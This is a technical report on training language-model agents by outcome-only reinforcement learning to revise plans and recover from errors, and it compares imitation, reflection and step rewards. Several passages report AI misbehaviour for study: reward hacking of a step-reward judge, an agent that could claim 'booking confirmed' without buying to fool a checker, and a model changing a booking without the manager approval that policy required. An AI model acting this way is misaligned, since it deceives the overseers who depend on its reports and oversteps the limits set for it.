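# AI agents that learn to correct their own plans from final-goal reward alone

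## What these agents are and where the method came from

In this report, an AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and receives the result until it declares the task finished or runs out of allowed actions. Developers often train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks many times and rewarded behaviour is made more likely. In the simplest version, the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, not for the steps along the way. Agents trained this way often learn to abandon a failing step and change their plan without being shown how.

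### The agent loop

Suppose an agent has to book a return train trip for less than 200 euros. It searches a travel site, picks a train and fills in the passenger form, but the payment page returns an error. It tries again and gets the same error. The agent then opens the railway's own site, finds the same train for 150 euros and buys the ticket there.

The full record of this attempt, from the request to the confirmation page, is a trajectory. The rule by which the model chose each action is its policy, and the policy is what training changes. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, put this compactly. Given a task x, the agent at turn t draws its next action from a probability distribution

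π(aₜ | x, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁),

where each a is an earlier action and each o is what the environment returned after it. Everything that has happened so far stands to the right of the bar. An error message is therefore part of the input to the next choice, and a policy can respond to it without any separate module for detecting mistakes.

When the attempt ends, a checking program gives it a score of 1 if the agent reached the goal and 0 if not. This score is the final-goal reward, also called outcome reward. A designer could instead give step rewards, for example one for finding a suitable train and another for completing the form. The final-goal reward is the same for a booking that went smoothly and one that needed a detour through a second site, so the agent gets no extra reward for recovering from a problem. Training makes the agent more likely to take the detour only because attempts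 that include it succeed more often than attempts in which the agent keeps resubmitting a broken form.

Switching to the railway's site was a plan revision, a change in the intended next steps made in response to what had happened. Getting the ticket despite the error was a recovery. The two often occur together, but an agent may also revise its plan when nothing has gone wrong, such as when it finds a cheaper train, or recover without a new plan, such as when a second payment attempt succeeds.

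Some recoveries come entirely from the software around the model. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents for long tasks, separates the agent from its harness, the software that runs the loop, executes the actions and may have its own retry logic. If the harness automatically resubmits failed payments, a successful booking is no evidence that the model has learned anything about failed payments.

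### Three meanings of self-correction

The literature uses "self-correction" for activities that have little in common. In one, called intrinsic self-correction, a model is asked to reconsider its answer without new information. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) concluded that the models of the time could not improve their reasoning this way, and recommended using valid outside feedback wherever it was available.

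Later results are more mixed. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 openly available models answer questions and then revise their answers. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 model settings on a reading test, 10 of 28 on school arithmetic and 9 of 26 on causal inference. It also produced some large gains: one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, went from 17.4% to 43.0% on the arithmetic, repairing 381 wrong answers while spoiling 44 right ones. Simple bookkeeping explains much of the variation. If A is the share of answers that were right at first, P the share of wrong answers that revision repairs and S the share of right answers that it spoils, accuracy changes by

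(1 − A) × P − A × S.

If P is 30% and S is 5%, a model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 12.5 percentage points, while one that starts at 90% loses 1.5 because it has few errors to repair and many right answers to spoil. The gains also depend on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found the largest and most consistent gains on logic puzzles in which a model can test a proposed solution against the stated conditions. On these puzzles, a second pass removed about 66% of the errors on average.

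Revising a plan after feedback from the environment is different, because the feedback gives the agent new information. In the booking example, the agent learned from the payment error that the site was broken, which it could not have learned by rereading its plan. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the announcement of an agent that searches the web and writes reports, includes a real example. In one sample task, the agent had to find a particular article in a set of 2012 conference proceedings. Partway through, it had trouble with a web page. The published summary of its reasoning trace (the text a model writes to itself before it acts) lists possible causes, including a block on the agent, and then some workarounds: a cached copy of the page, or a search for specific phrases. The agent searched, and the next entry in the summary identifies four candidate articles.

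Self-correction can also mean using information from a failed attempt in the next one. Suppose the booking agent never thought of the railway's site and used its whole turn budget, the maximum number of actions allowed, on the broken form. If its second attempt begins with a record of the first, or a note on why it failed, the agent can go straight to the railway's site. Reinforcement learning also uses failures, but it changes the policy for every later task, whereas the note helps only an agent that can read it.

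The discussion below covers how agents revise a plan after feedback and how they use a failure in the next attempt. Both depend on new information that experiments on rewriting answers don't provide, so those experiments are weak evidence for or against either one.

### Workflows and written reflection

Many earlier agents were workflows, in which a person writes the sequence of steps and the software calls a language model at some of them. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the shift away from such systems, describes them as modular and fairly easy to interpret, but brittle when something happens that the workflow's author did not foresee. For example, a workflow for booking trips will try a second site only if its author wrote that branch.

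Josh Tobin, one of the leads of OpenAI's deep research, described the same weakness in *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview recorded three weeks after the product's launch. At an earlier startup, his team had built agents as graphs of operations with language models at some of the nodes. These agents were quick to prototype but broke down in real use because nobody could anticipate every situation. The models were also bad at the decisions the graph left to them because they had never been trained to make them. Tobin and fellow lead Isa Fulford were selling the alternative, but they still saw uses for workflows. Fulford recommended them for predictable processes, and Tobin wanted to keep hard rules, such as never letting the model touch a certain database, in human-written code. Such rules are useful for trained agents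 too, because software can enforce them regardless of what the policy has learned.

Prompting a model to reflect on its failures leaves more of the decisions to the model. The best-known version is *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023). The agent attempts a task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt failed, a language model reads the trajectory and writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do instead. The environment resets, and the agent tries again with that account in its input. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change.

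Shinn and colleagues tried this on 134 simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, a text environment where an agent might have to find a spatula or chill a tomato. A crude rule triggered reflection when the agent had repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles or had taken more than 30 actions. Over 12 trials the agent completed 130 of the tasks, while a version without reflection stopped improving after the sixth or seventh. The count includes tasks solved on any trial, which is a more lenient standard than success on the first. In a separate test on question answering, written reflection added 8 percentage points over showing the agent only its last trajectory.

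The paper acknowledges that the method relies on the model's ability to evaluate itself and has no guarantee of success. The agent also kept only its last three reflections, so older lessons were lost. Reflexion is still in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) includes it among several types of agent for household automation and says its advantage is that it avoids the heavy computation of training by reinforcement learning.

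### Imitation and the states that errors create

Imitation learning does change the policy, by training the model to reproduce the actions of an expert, either a person or a stronger model. One obstacle is obtaining demonstrations. Sang and colleagues point out that recording a complete demonstration of a task such as writing a research report, including all the searching and reading that precede the writing, is prohibitively expensive and often infeasible.

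A harder problem is that demonstrations mostly cover the situations experts get into. An expert booking a trip rarely enters the wrong month, so the demonstrations contain few examples of someone noticing that mistake and correcting it. When an imitating agent makes the mistake, it reaches a page unlike anything in its training and is more likely to choose badly again. Researchers use the term "covariate shift" for this mismatch between the states an agent sees in training and those it encounters in use.

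Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how an imitator's errors can compound. If it errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes in expectation over T steps. Roughly, one factor of T counts the steps where a first mistake can happen, and the other counts the later steps that mistake can spoil. With ε at 1% and T at 20, the bound is 4 mistakes, compared with 0.2 if errors did not compound.

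This is a worst case, and the same paper also gives a bound that can be lower. If the agent's error rate is ε in the states it visits itself, its expected extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. u is small for a mistyped date, which an expert would correct in a step or two, but large for a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger to bring training closer to this better case. The learner acts, the expert says what it would have done in each state the learner reached, and the learner is retrained with those answers added to the training data. However, *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case no algorithm avoids the quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert throughout.

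Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, measured how far language-model agents drift from the expert they imitate. They took two agents that had learned to fix software bugs by imitating a stronger model, ran the imitators and the expert 50 times each on ten problems, and compared numerical representations of their histories turn by turn. The distance between imitator and expert dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. To correct the drift, they let the imitator begin an attempt and had the expert take over at a random point in the first 30 turns. They kept the attempts that passed the software's tests and trained only on the expert's turns. In one such attempt, the imitator spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug before the expert took over, found it and fixed it. Ordinary expert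 data seldom contain such recoveries. Compared with ordinary imitation, the method raised the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, by a relative 14% for a smaller model and 13% for a larger one.

In reinforcement learning, the agent acts without an expert taking over, so its training data include its own mistakes and what it did next. Li and colleagues show that imitation and reinforcement learning can share one formula, in which training raises the probability of an action in a given state in proportion to a weight. In imitation, the states and actions come from the expert, and every action has a weight of 1. In reinforcement learning, they come from the agent, and the weight is the advantage, which measures how much better the action did than average. If the agent happens to recover from a mistake, training can therefore make the actions that led to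 the recovery more likely.

Weak agents may hardly ever succeed, which leaves them very little to learn from when the only reward is for reaching the final goal. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on software tasks. Before training, it solved 11.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Reinforcement learning with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task, raised this to 11.6%, while plain imitation raised it to 22.9% and a version of the imitation method DAgger to 27.3%. The three methods ranked in the same order on an 8-billion-parameter model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to reinforcement learning, which had 293 training tasks while the other methods could draw on 2,338. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume that final-goal reward beats imitation for every starting model.

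### How the method reached products

Companies used final-goal reward to train reasoning models, such as DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Agents that act on the web followed in 2025. OpenAI released deep research on 2 February 2025 and described its training as end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, meaning that one model learned the whole job, with no separately built parts. OpenAI wrote that the model learned through this training to plan and carry out a search over many steps, backtracking and reacting to new information where necessary.

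The announcement supports that sentence with sample trajectories and benchmark scores. Deep research answered 26.6% of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of more than 3,000 expert-level questions, while OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1 answered 9.1%. But deep research had a web browser and a programming tool for the test, and it was built on o3, a stronger model than o1. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Fulford credited o3 with much of deep research's analytical ability. OpenAI didn't publish results for the same model with the same tools but without the end-to-end training, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the backtracking came from that training. The announcement also doesn't explain how the reward worked. A few months later, TWIML AI's *How OpenAI Builds AI Agents That Think and Act with Josh Tobin* (2025), a podcast summary, credited reinforcement learning with helping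 OpenAI's agents recover from failures more easily, but it didn't include a measurement either.

*Kimi-Researcher*, published by the Chinese company Moonshot AI on 20 June 2025, gives more detail. It describes a research agent with a search tool, a text browser and a tool for running code. The agent averaged 23 reasoning steps per task and explored more than 200 web addresses. Moonshot rewarded it for correct final results, with an adjustment that favoured shorter successful attempts. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8.6% to 26.9%, which the company attributes almost entirely to end-to-end reinforcement learning. Moonshot argues against the alternatives much as OpenAI does, saying that workflows need rewriting whenever the model or the environment changes, and that demonstrations of long tasks are hard to label and become outdated as tools change.

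A before-and-after score for one model is better evidence than a comparison between different products, but this one was reported by the developer and has no control, such as the same starting model trained for as long by imitation. An exam score also doesn't measure recovery. The agent could have gained those 18 points by searching more, choosing better sources or using its tools more competently, without getting better at recovering when a plan fails.

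The method has since become common. Li and colleagues describe reinforcement learning from automatically checked results as a prominent way to train agents, especially for software, where tests supply the reward. According to Kimi, Moonshot's product site, the company's later model K2.5 learned through reinforcement learning to direct a group of agents working in parallel. In *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, a 2026 interview about the model GPT-5.5, The Transcript Desk describes reinforcement learning as moving from mathematics and coding contests into messier real-world work. The survey by Chen and colleagues includes 130 papers chiefly about reinforcement learning for long tasks, which reflects research interest more than use in products. Chen and colleagues also report a common difficulty in this work. As tasks grow longer, a single score at the end gives the learner less and less information about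 which steps mattered, so many researchers try to reward the steps as well.

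## Deciding whether to reward the result or the steps

To reward the final goal, a designer needs a way to check whether the agent reached it. Rewarding the steps requires the same check, because otherwise the designer can't tell whether the step rewards made the agent better at the task.

### Ways of checking a goal

For software tasks, the check is usually a set of tests. *Endless Terminals* (Gandhi, Garg and colleagues, 2026) introduces a pipeline that generates tasks for agents working at the command line. For each task, the pipeline writes a description, sets up an environment and produces tests for completion, then filters the tasks for solvability. It made 3,255 tasks without human labelling, ranging from managing log files to database operations. Each attempt earned a single pass-or-fail reward at the end.

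When an agent works in business systems, a program can compare the records the agent leaves with those the task requires. Microsoft built the ThinkingBox test environment for this purpose, with 507 tasks from five business domains. The company's motivating example is an agent that told a traveller it had added a request to a hotel booking, though the booking's special-requests field was still empty. A grader reading only the agent's last message might have passed it.

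Kundu and Milletari (2026), in *ThinkingBox*, used the same check as a reward. In one test task, a traveller asks to move a $1,450 booking from a suite to a deluxe room, which company policy allows only with a manager's approval. The openly available model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on other tasks, it left the booking and the payments untouched in all 20. Across the full set of 507 tasks, the number it passed on all 20 attempts rose from 38 to 107. A check of this kind must also cover what should stay the same, because one that tested only for the requested room would have rewarded the unauthorised change.

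An agent shouldn't lose reward because a server crashed. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*, the ThinkingBox environment reports infrastructure failures separately and never counts them as failed tasks. It also hides the grading code from the agent.

For questions with a short answer, a program can extract the agent's answer, put it in a standard form and compare it with a stored one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on errors in automatic checking, lists text rules, numerical tolerances and symbolic algebra as ways to compare them. A lucky guess passes such a check, which counts as an error if the designer wants sound reasoning but not if the designer only wants right answers.

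A simple program can't check whether an agent has met some goals, such as producing a well-edited film trailer. For these goals, designers have another language model judge the result, usually against written criteria. Such a judge can grade almost anything, but its mistakes may follow patterns that an agent can learn to exploit.

### False passes and false failures

A false pass rewards an attempt that failed, and a false failure gives nothing to one that succeeded. Suppose the booking agent succeeds in 60% of attempts when it switches to the railway's own site, and in 20% when it keeps resubmitting the broken form. Suppose also that the checker passes 10% of failed attempts and rejects 20% of successful ones. The measured success rates are then

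- switching: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52%
- resubmitting: 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 24%

Switching still looks better, but the gap has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 28. In general, if p is the true success rate, f the false-pass rate and m the false-failure rate, the measured rate is

f + (1 − f − m) × p.

Training compares attempts at the same task with one another, so the constant f cancels. This leaves the true gap multiplied by a factor of 1 − f − m, which is 0.7 here. If this factor is zero, the agent learns nothing about the goal, and if it is negative, training favours failed attempts.

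This calculation assumes that the errors are random. If the checker instead searches the agent's last message for the words "booking confirmed", an agent that writes them without buying anything passes every time, which beats the 52% it would get for honest work. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a policy can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. The systematic error becomes exploitable once the policy triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it. Systematic false failures can be just as damaging to an agent that should learn to recover. If the checker accepts only bookings made on the first site, every successful booking on another site scores 0, and the agent learns to keep resubmitting the form.

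Random errors do less harm than systematic ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports an experiment that added random errors to rewards from unit tests. The model's best average test score was 0.892 when both error rates were 5%, 0.869 when both were 30% and 0.781 when both were 50%. At 50% the factor 1 − f − m is zero, so most of the 0.781 presumably came from abilities the model already had. Nearly all the figures come from a single training run per setting, so small differences between them mean little. Even so, they suggest that a designer should worry more about rare systematic errors than about more frequent random ones.

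### How much more data final scores require

Several theorists have calculated how much harder it is to learn from one score per attempt than from a reward at each step. Their theorems concern idealised learners, not language models, but the assumptions help show where feedback on the final result alone is likely to work.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie studied learning from recorded attempts that carry only a total score in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025). Their method first fits a rule that assigns each step a reward, so that the rewards in each attempt add up as nearly as possible to its total score. It then uses the rule to fill in the missing step rewards and passes the data to an ordinary learning algorithm. They proved that the error added by filling in the rewards grows only as the number of steps to the power 3/2, and shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts.

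For this to hold, the total must be a sum of step rewards, each depending only on the current situation and action. The true rule for step rewards must be among those the learner considers, and the records must cover the situations a new policy would meet and the actions it would take. They don't have to cover whole plans, which would take far more records. For example, if an agent acts at random in a task with 20 steps and two possible actions at each, any particular sequence of 20 actions turns up about once in a million attempts, but each action at a given step turns up in half of them.

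Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculate more exactly how much extra data final-only feedback requires. For a task with H steps, each worth between 0 and 1, and an allowed error of ε in the total, a learner that sees only totals needs on the order of H⁴/ε² recorded attempts. Under similar assumptions, the known minimum with step rewards is on the order of H³/ε², so doubling the task length multiplies the data needed by 16 instead of 8. The task they used to prove this has a fixed chain of situations with two actions at each. There is nothing to explore and no randomness in what follows an action, so the extra data is needed only because H rewards are compressed into one number.

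Learning from the final result alone can take far more data when the goal requires every step to succeed, so that the score is a product instead of a sum. Ren and Xie proved that a learner may then need on the order of 2^H recorded attempts for a task with H steps, even if the records cover every individual action well. For example, someone randomly flipping the 20 switches on a lock opens it about once in a million tries, and a failure looks the same whether one switch was wrong or all of them.

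Most agent tasks allow more mistakes than such locks, even when the reward is pass-or-fail. An agent can still complete a booking after a payment fails, for example, so it doesn't need to get every action right. It also doesn't start by acting at random. If a language model gets each of 20 steps right with 90% probability, it will complete the task in about 12% of attempts even if no errors are allowed. The theorem is more of a concern for long tasks in which early mistakes are permanent and the starting model is weak.

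Language-model agents usually gather their own attempts during training. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case and gives an algorithm that needs on the order of C × H³/ε² attempts, leaving out a factor for the complexity of the learner's models. The paper scales the total score to lie between 0 and 1, so this result can't be compared directly with the H⁴ for recorded data. C measures how hard it is for one body of data to cover everything the candidate policies might do. It is small if different policies keep passing through similar situations and large if each leads somewhere new. The learner's models must also represent the true rewards, the long-term value of each action, and the estimates the learner forms when working backwards from later steps.

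Learning from final scores alone can be hard even when the task is short. Chen, Jia and colleagues constructed a two-step task in which the reward depends on d features of the situation and action. The number of attempts needed grows exponentially in d with final scores alone, but only as d² with step rewards. They also found that the two-stage approach that works for recorded data can fail when the learner has to explore. A learner that first fits a rule for step rewards and then explores according to that rule can get stuck, never collecting the data that would correct the rule.

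### When step rewards change the best behaviour

Step rewards can reduce the amount of data needed, but they can also make a worse plan the most rewarding one. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state exactly when this can't happen. At any point in an attempt, take the actions that allow the highest total of step rewards from there on. All of them must also be among the actions that allow the highest final-goal reward. In symbols,

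A_step(h) ⊆ A_goal(h) for every history h,

where h is everything that has happened so far and each A is a set of best actions. Even a tie can violate the condition, because the agent then has no reason to prefer the better action.

Even a natural rule, such as rewarding each action by the agent's chance of success after taking it, can fail this test. Suppose the booking agent first chooses between a travel site and the railway's site. The travel site leads to a suitable ticket 90% of the time, whatever the agent does next. The railway's site offers two fares, one that always meets the goal and one that never does, and an untrained agent picks between them at random. Its chance of success is therefore 90% after choosing the travel site and 50% after choosing the railway's.

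| Plan | Reward for first action | Reward for second action | Total | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel site | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 90% |
| Railway's site, right fare | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 100% |

Using the travel site earns more reward, although using the railway's site with the right fare is the better plan. Adding the final-goal reward doesn't change this, because the expected totals become 2.7 for the travel site and 2.5 for the railway's site.

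The remedy is to reward each action for how much it changes the chance of success. An untrained agent that also picks the site at random starts with a 70% chance. Choosing the travel site then earns +0.2 and the purchase earns 0, for a total of 0.2. Choosing the railway's site earns −0.2 and the right fare earns +0.5, for a total of 0.3, so the better plan earns more. This change is called the action's advantage. Jia and colleagues proved that the advantages of any policy can serve as step rewards, while raw chances of success can lead to inferior behaviour. Over a whole attempt, the advantages add up on average to the difference in success rate between the agent and the policy used for comparison, so maximising the average total also maximises the agent's success rate.

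Potential-based shaping, an older technique that Wu and colleagues use, works in a similar way. The designer gives every situation a score and adds each change in that score to the final-goal reward. If the score ends at zero, the intermediate scores cancel out and the best actions stay the same.

In the booking example, the better plan begins with a loss of 0.2, so an agent that maximizes only the next reward would still avoid it. Wu and colleagues tested such short-sighted rewards on small models that had to identify a hidden target and could get information from tools, at a penalty, before answering. The task was simple enough to compute the best policy exactly. Models trained on the final reward came closest to that policy. Models rewarded for immediate progress came closest to a one-step lookahead rule, while those with shaped rewards stayed near the best policy. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small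 language model, showed the same difference between final and one-step rewards when given the task in ordinary language.

These were small tasks with hand-written rewards, and nobody can check Wu and colleagues' condition exactly for an agent on the open web. But short-sightedness clearly makes it harder for an agent to recover from a mistake, because the first step often means abandoning work that seems nearly finished. Some designers accept short-sightedness for safety. The training method MONA, for example, limits the agent's incentive to set up rewards several steps ahead.

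### Step rewards in a video-editing agent

Early studies by Uesato and colleagues (2022) and Lightman and colleagues (2023) compared feedback on the final result with feedback on each step in written solutions to mathematics problems. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) compares the two in agents that edit film trailers. The agents had four kinds of task: choosing shots, ordering them, setting the cut points, and adding sound and transitions to a rough edit, which the researchers call Fine Cut. The researchers trained the agents on 716 tasks and tested them on 81 from films they had not seen.

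Zhao and colleagues trained copies of the same 9-billion-parameter model for 50 updates each. One learned from the final score alone. For the others, a judge model also scored every turn, and each turn's advantage became

advantage of the whole attempt + λ × advantage of the turn.

The weight λ stayed at 0.5 throughout one run. In another, it stayed at 0.5 for 20 updates and then fell to zero by update 30.

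| Training | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Attempts cut off | Turns per attempt | Turns with self-correction wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 0.152 | 1.5% | 41.7 | 17.7% |
| Final reward only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 0.3% | 45.1 | 19.0% |
| Fixed step-reward weight | 0.334 | 0.239 | 44.1% | 82.4 | 24.8% |
| Decaying step-reward weight | 0.447 | 0.293 | 6.2% | 56.9 | 36.0% |

With the fixed weight, the agent learned to do more of what the judge scored highly. It looked at more frames and made three times as many tool calls as the agent trained on the final reward alone. In 44.1% of attempts it ran out of budget, often without committing to a result. After update 30, its step rewards kept rising while its final scores fell, which is a form of reward hacking. Reducing the weight to zero undid most of the damage.

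The agent with the fixed weight also used self-correcting language more often than the one trained on the final reward, but it scored lower overall. The measure counts explicit markers of correction even when the correction is wrong, so it is poor evidence that an agent recovered from its mistakes.

Almost all of the benefit from decaying step rewards came from Fine Cut, where the untrained model averaged 87 turns per attempt. On the other three kinds of task, the average score was 0.568 with decaying step rewards and 0.559 with the final reward alone. This may be because a final score gives every turn the same credit, which misleads the learner more when good and bad turns are thoroughly mixed. A judge rated 36% of the untrained model's turns in Fine Cut as bad and only 17% as good, compared with 9% to 12% bad and 43% to 55% good in the other tasks.

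The size of the gain is uncertain. The score for Fine Cut comes entirely from a model judge, though not the one that judged the steps. The researchers repeated the evaluation four times, but this doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. They also chose when to reduce the weight after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong, so the same schedule may not suit another task.

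### Dividing up the credit from the final result

An alternative is to let the final result decide whether an attempt deserves credit or blame, and use information about the steps only to divide that credit or blame among them. *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization* (Yang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called TASPO, which multiplies the attempt's advantage by a different weight at each turn. The weights are positive, stay within set limits and average 1. For example, a successful attempt with an advantage of +1 might give its three actions credits of 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. The total is the same as if each action had received 1, and because the weights are positive, no action in a successful attempt receives negative credit.

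To find the weights, another language model extracts advice from successful attempts at the same task, keeping only what applies to the attempt in question. The method then compares how likely the agent's policy is to choose each action with and without that advice. Actions that the advice makes relatively more likely get more of the credit after a success and less of the blame after a failure.

TASPO improved on GRPO by an average of 10.6% across three sets of tasks and three small models, with the same number of attempts and updates. On the ALFWorld household tasks, one 3-billion-parameter model went from 74.2% to 86.3%. But a 7-billion-parameter model improved only from 75.0% to 76.4% on a simulated shopping site. The paper leaves the values of two important settings blank, so other researchers can't reproduce the results exactly from its text.

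When every attempt at a task fails, TASPO can't extract advice and falls back on GRPO. TASPO also never changes whether credit is positive or negative, so a clever recovery is still penalized, though less, if the attempt later fails for another reason.

### Learning to find errors from final verdicts

Rewarding only the final result can also produce a model that judges individual steps. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave a language model someone else's attempt at a problem. The model wrote out its reasoning, marked each step as right or wrong and then gave a verdict on the whole attempt. The reward was 1 if the verdict was correct and 0 if not, regardless of how the model had marked the steps.

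The model's marks became more accurate anyway. On ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or say that there is none, one 4-billion-parameter model rose from 63.8 to 77.7 on a 100-point scale. A version that reasons at greater length rose from 60.3 to 85.2. Both trained on only about 3,200 attempts. The improvement depended on written reasoning, since a model that gave its marks without it gained only 0.7 points.

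Fan and colleagues explain the result with an inequality:

information about the steps in the model's reasoning ≥ U − E − G.

U is the uncertainty about the verdict before the model starts to reason. E reflects how often its verdicts are wrong after training, and G is how uncertain the result would still be if we knew whether each step was correct. In mathematics G is small, since a solution with a wrong step usually ends in a wrong answer. If the model can't guess the verdict before reasoning but learns to get it right, its reasoning must contain information about the steps.

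G is larger in agent tasks because an agent may fail by never taking a necessary action or by giving up a search too early, with no single step that is clearly wrong. The gains were correspondingly smaller. On AgentProcessBench, a test that uses records of agents at work, three models improved their accuracy in finding the first error by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and the best reached 49.1%.

Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, learned a shortcut. Its verdicts steadily improved, but its ability to locate errors in mathematical solutions peaked early and then declined. These models were also judging others' finished attempts, and an agent must do more than find an error to recover from its own. The study makes it plausible that an agent can learn from final rewards to detect errors, but it doesn't show that such an agent will correct them.

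### Choosing for a given task

Final reward alone is a sensible default when the check is reliable, the starting model already succeeds some of the time and attempts are not very long. In the video-editing study, it remained competitive on tasks of 30 to 40 turns. It also requires much less scoring. Zhao and colleagues' judge scored each turn three times, or about 135 judgments for an attempt of 45 turns. Final reward also lets the agent recover in ways the designer never thought of, whereas step rewards written for the expected route may penalise a useful detour.

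The case for step rewards is stronger when attempts run to 60 turns or more, when good and bad turns are mixed, or when a single mistake ruins the attempt. They are safest where a program can check an intermediate result, such as whether a file exists or a system has accepted a form. If a model has to judge the steps, the designer can reward changes in the estimated chance of success instead of its level, and withdraw the step rewards as training goes on. The share of attempts that finish and the final score on unseen tasks are better guides to when to withdraw them than the agent's step score, which kept rising in the video study as the final score fell.

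Reweighting the final credit suits an agent that sometimes succeeds but learns too slowly. An agent that almost never succeeds gets little reward to learn from, with or without reweighting. Demonstrations or easier tasks are then a better start, as imitation was for the small software agent described earlier. If the final check has systematic errors, the designer should fix those before adding step rewards, since an agent that has learned to fool the check will look successful under either kind of reward.

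## Choosing a starting model that already makes some corrections

Reinforcement learning makes an agent more likely to repeat what it did in successful attempts, so it can't strengthen a correction that the agent never makes. The designer therefore needs to start with a model that sometimes corrects itself on the task, or first teach a model to do so.

### Why training needs something to strengthen

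Suppose the untrained booking agent switches to the railway's site in 5% of attempts, and 60% of those attempts succeed. If training uses 16 attempts at a task, the chance that at least one of them contains a successful switch is

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.6)¹⁶ ≈ 39%.

If the agent switches only once in 1,000 attempts, the chance falls to about 1%, and nearly all the reward comes from attempts that resubmit the broken form. In the extreme case, reinforcement learning can't improve a model that never produces a correct answer, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. It is a separate question whether training can take an agent beyond what its starting model reaches in many tries.

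Two models of the same size can improve by very different amounts from the same training. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compares two 3-billion-parameter models trained on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores, but after training Qwen-2.5-3B solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama. A larger model doesn't necessarily do better, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 also rarely abandoned failing approaches before training.

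To test whether these habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama on worked examples that included backtracking. After the same reinforcement learning, it matched Qwen. Examples with wrong final answers worked just as well, but examples of the same length filled with placeholder text left Llama at roughly 30% to 35%. The improvement therefore came from the behaviour in the examples, not from their correct answers or length. The experiment covers only one game and two small models, but it is stronger evidence than a comparison of models because the researchers changed the behaviour directly.

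### The "aha moment" in DeepSeek-R1

Much of the belief that corrections can emerge from reward alone goes back to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek described in a January 2025 report. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the later journal version, describes training the model without demonstrations, using rewards for correct final answers and a fixed output format. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer and included more checking.

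During training, the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often, which Guo and colleagues call an "aha moment". In their example, the model stops partway through an equation, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and starts again.

Liu and colleagues then ran DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek had trained into R1-Zero, on 500 competition problems. Its answers already contained self-reflection, sometimes with an "Aha!" or a "Wait, I'm overthinking". Self-reflection was more frequent in R1-Zero's answers, which suggests that training strengthened an existing behaviour instead of creating a new one.

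The two groups looked for different signs. Liu and colleagues left "wait" off their list of key phrases because it produced too many false positives. They counted a reflection only when an answer contained a more specific phrase, such as "recheck" or "think again", and another language model also detected reflection. Searching for phrases can also miss real corrections. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions a replication in which the model corrected itself in complex ways without announcing an "aha moment".

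Answers with reflection were not reliably more accurate. Liu and colleagues drew 100 answers from R1-Zero to each question on which it had reflected at least once in eight tries. On nearly half of these questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without. The growing length of R1-Zero's answers is weak evidence of reflection, because standard GRPO penalises a long wrong answer less per word than a short one.

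### A million reasoning traces

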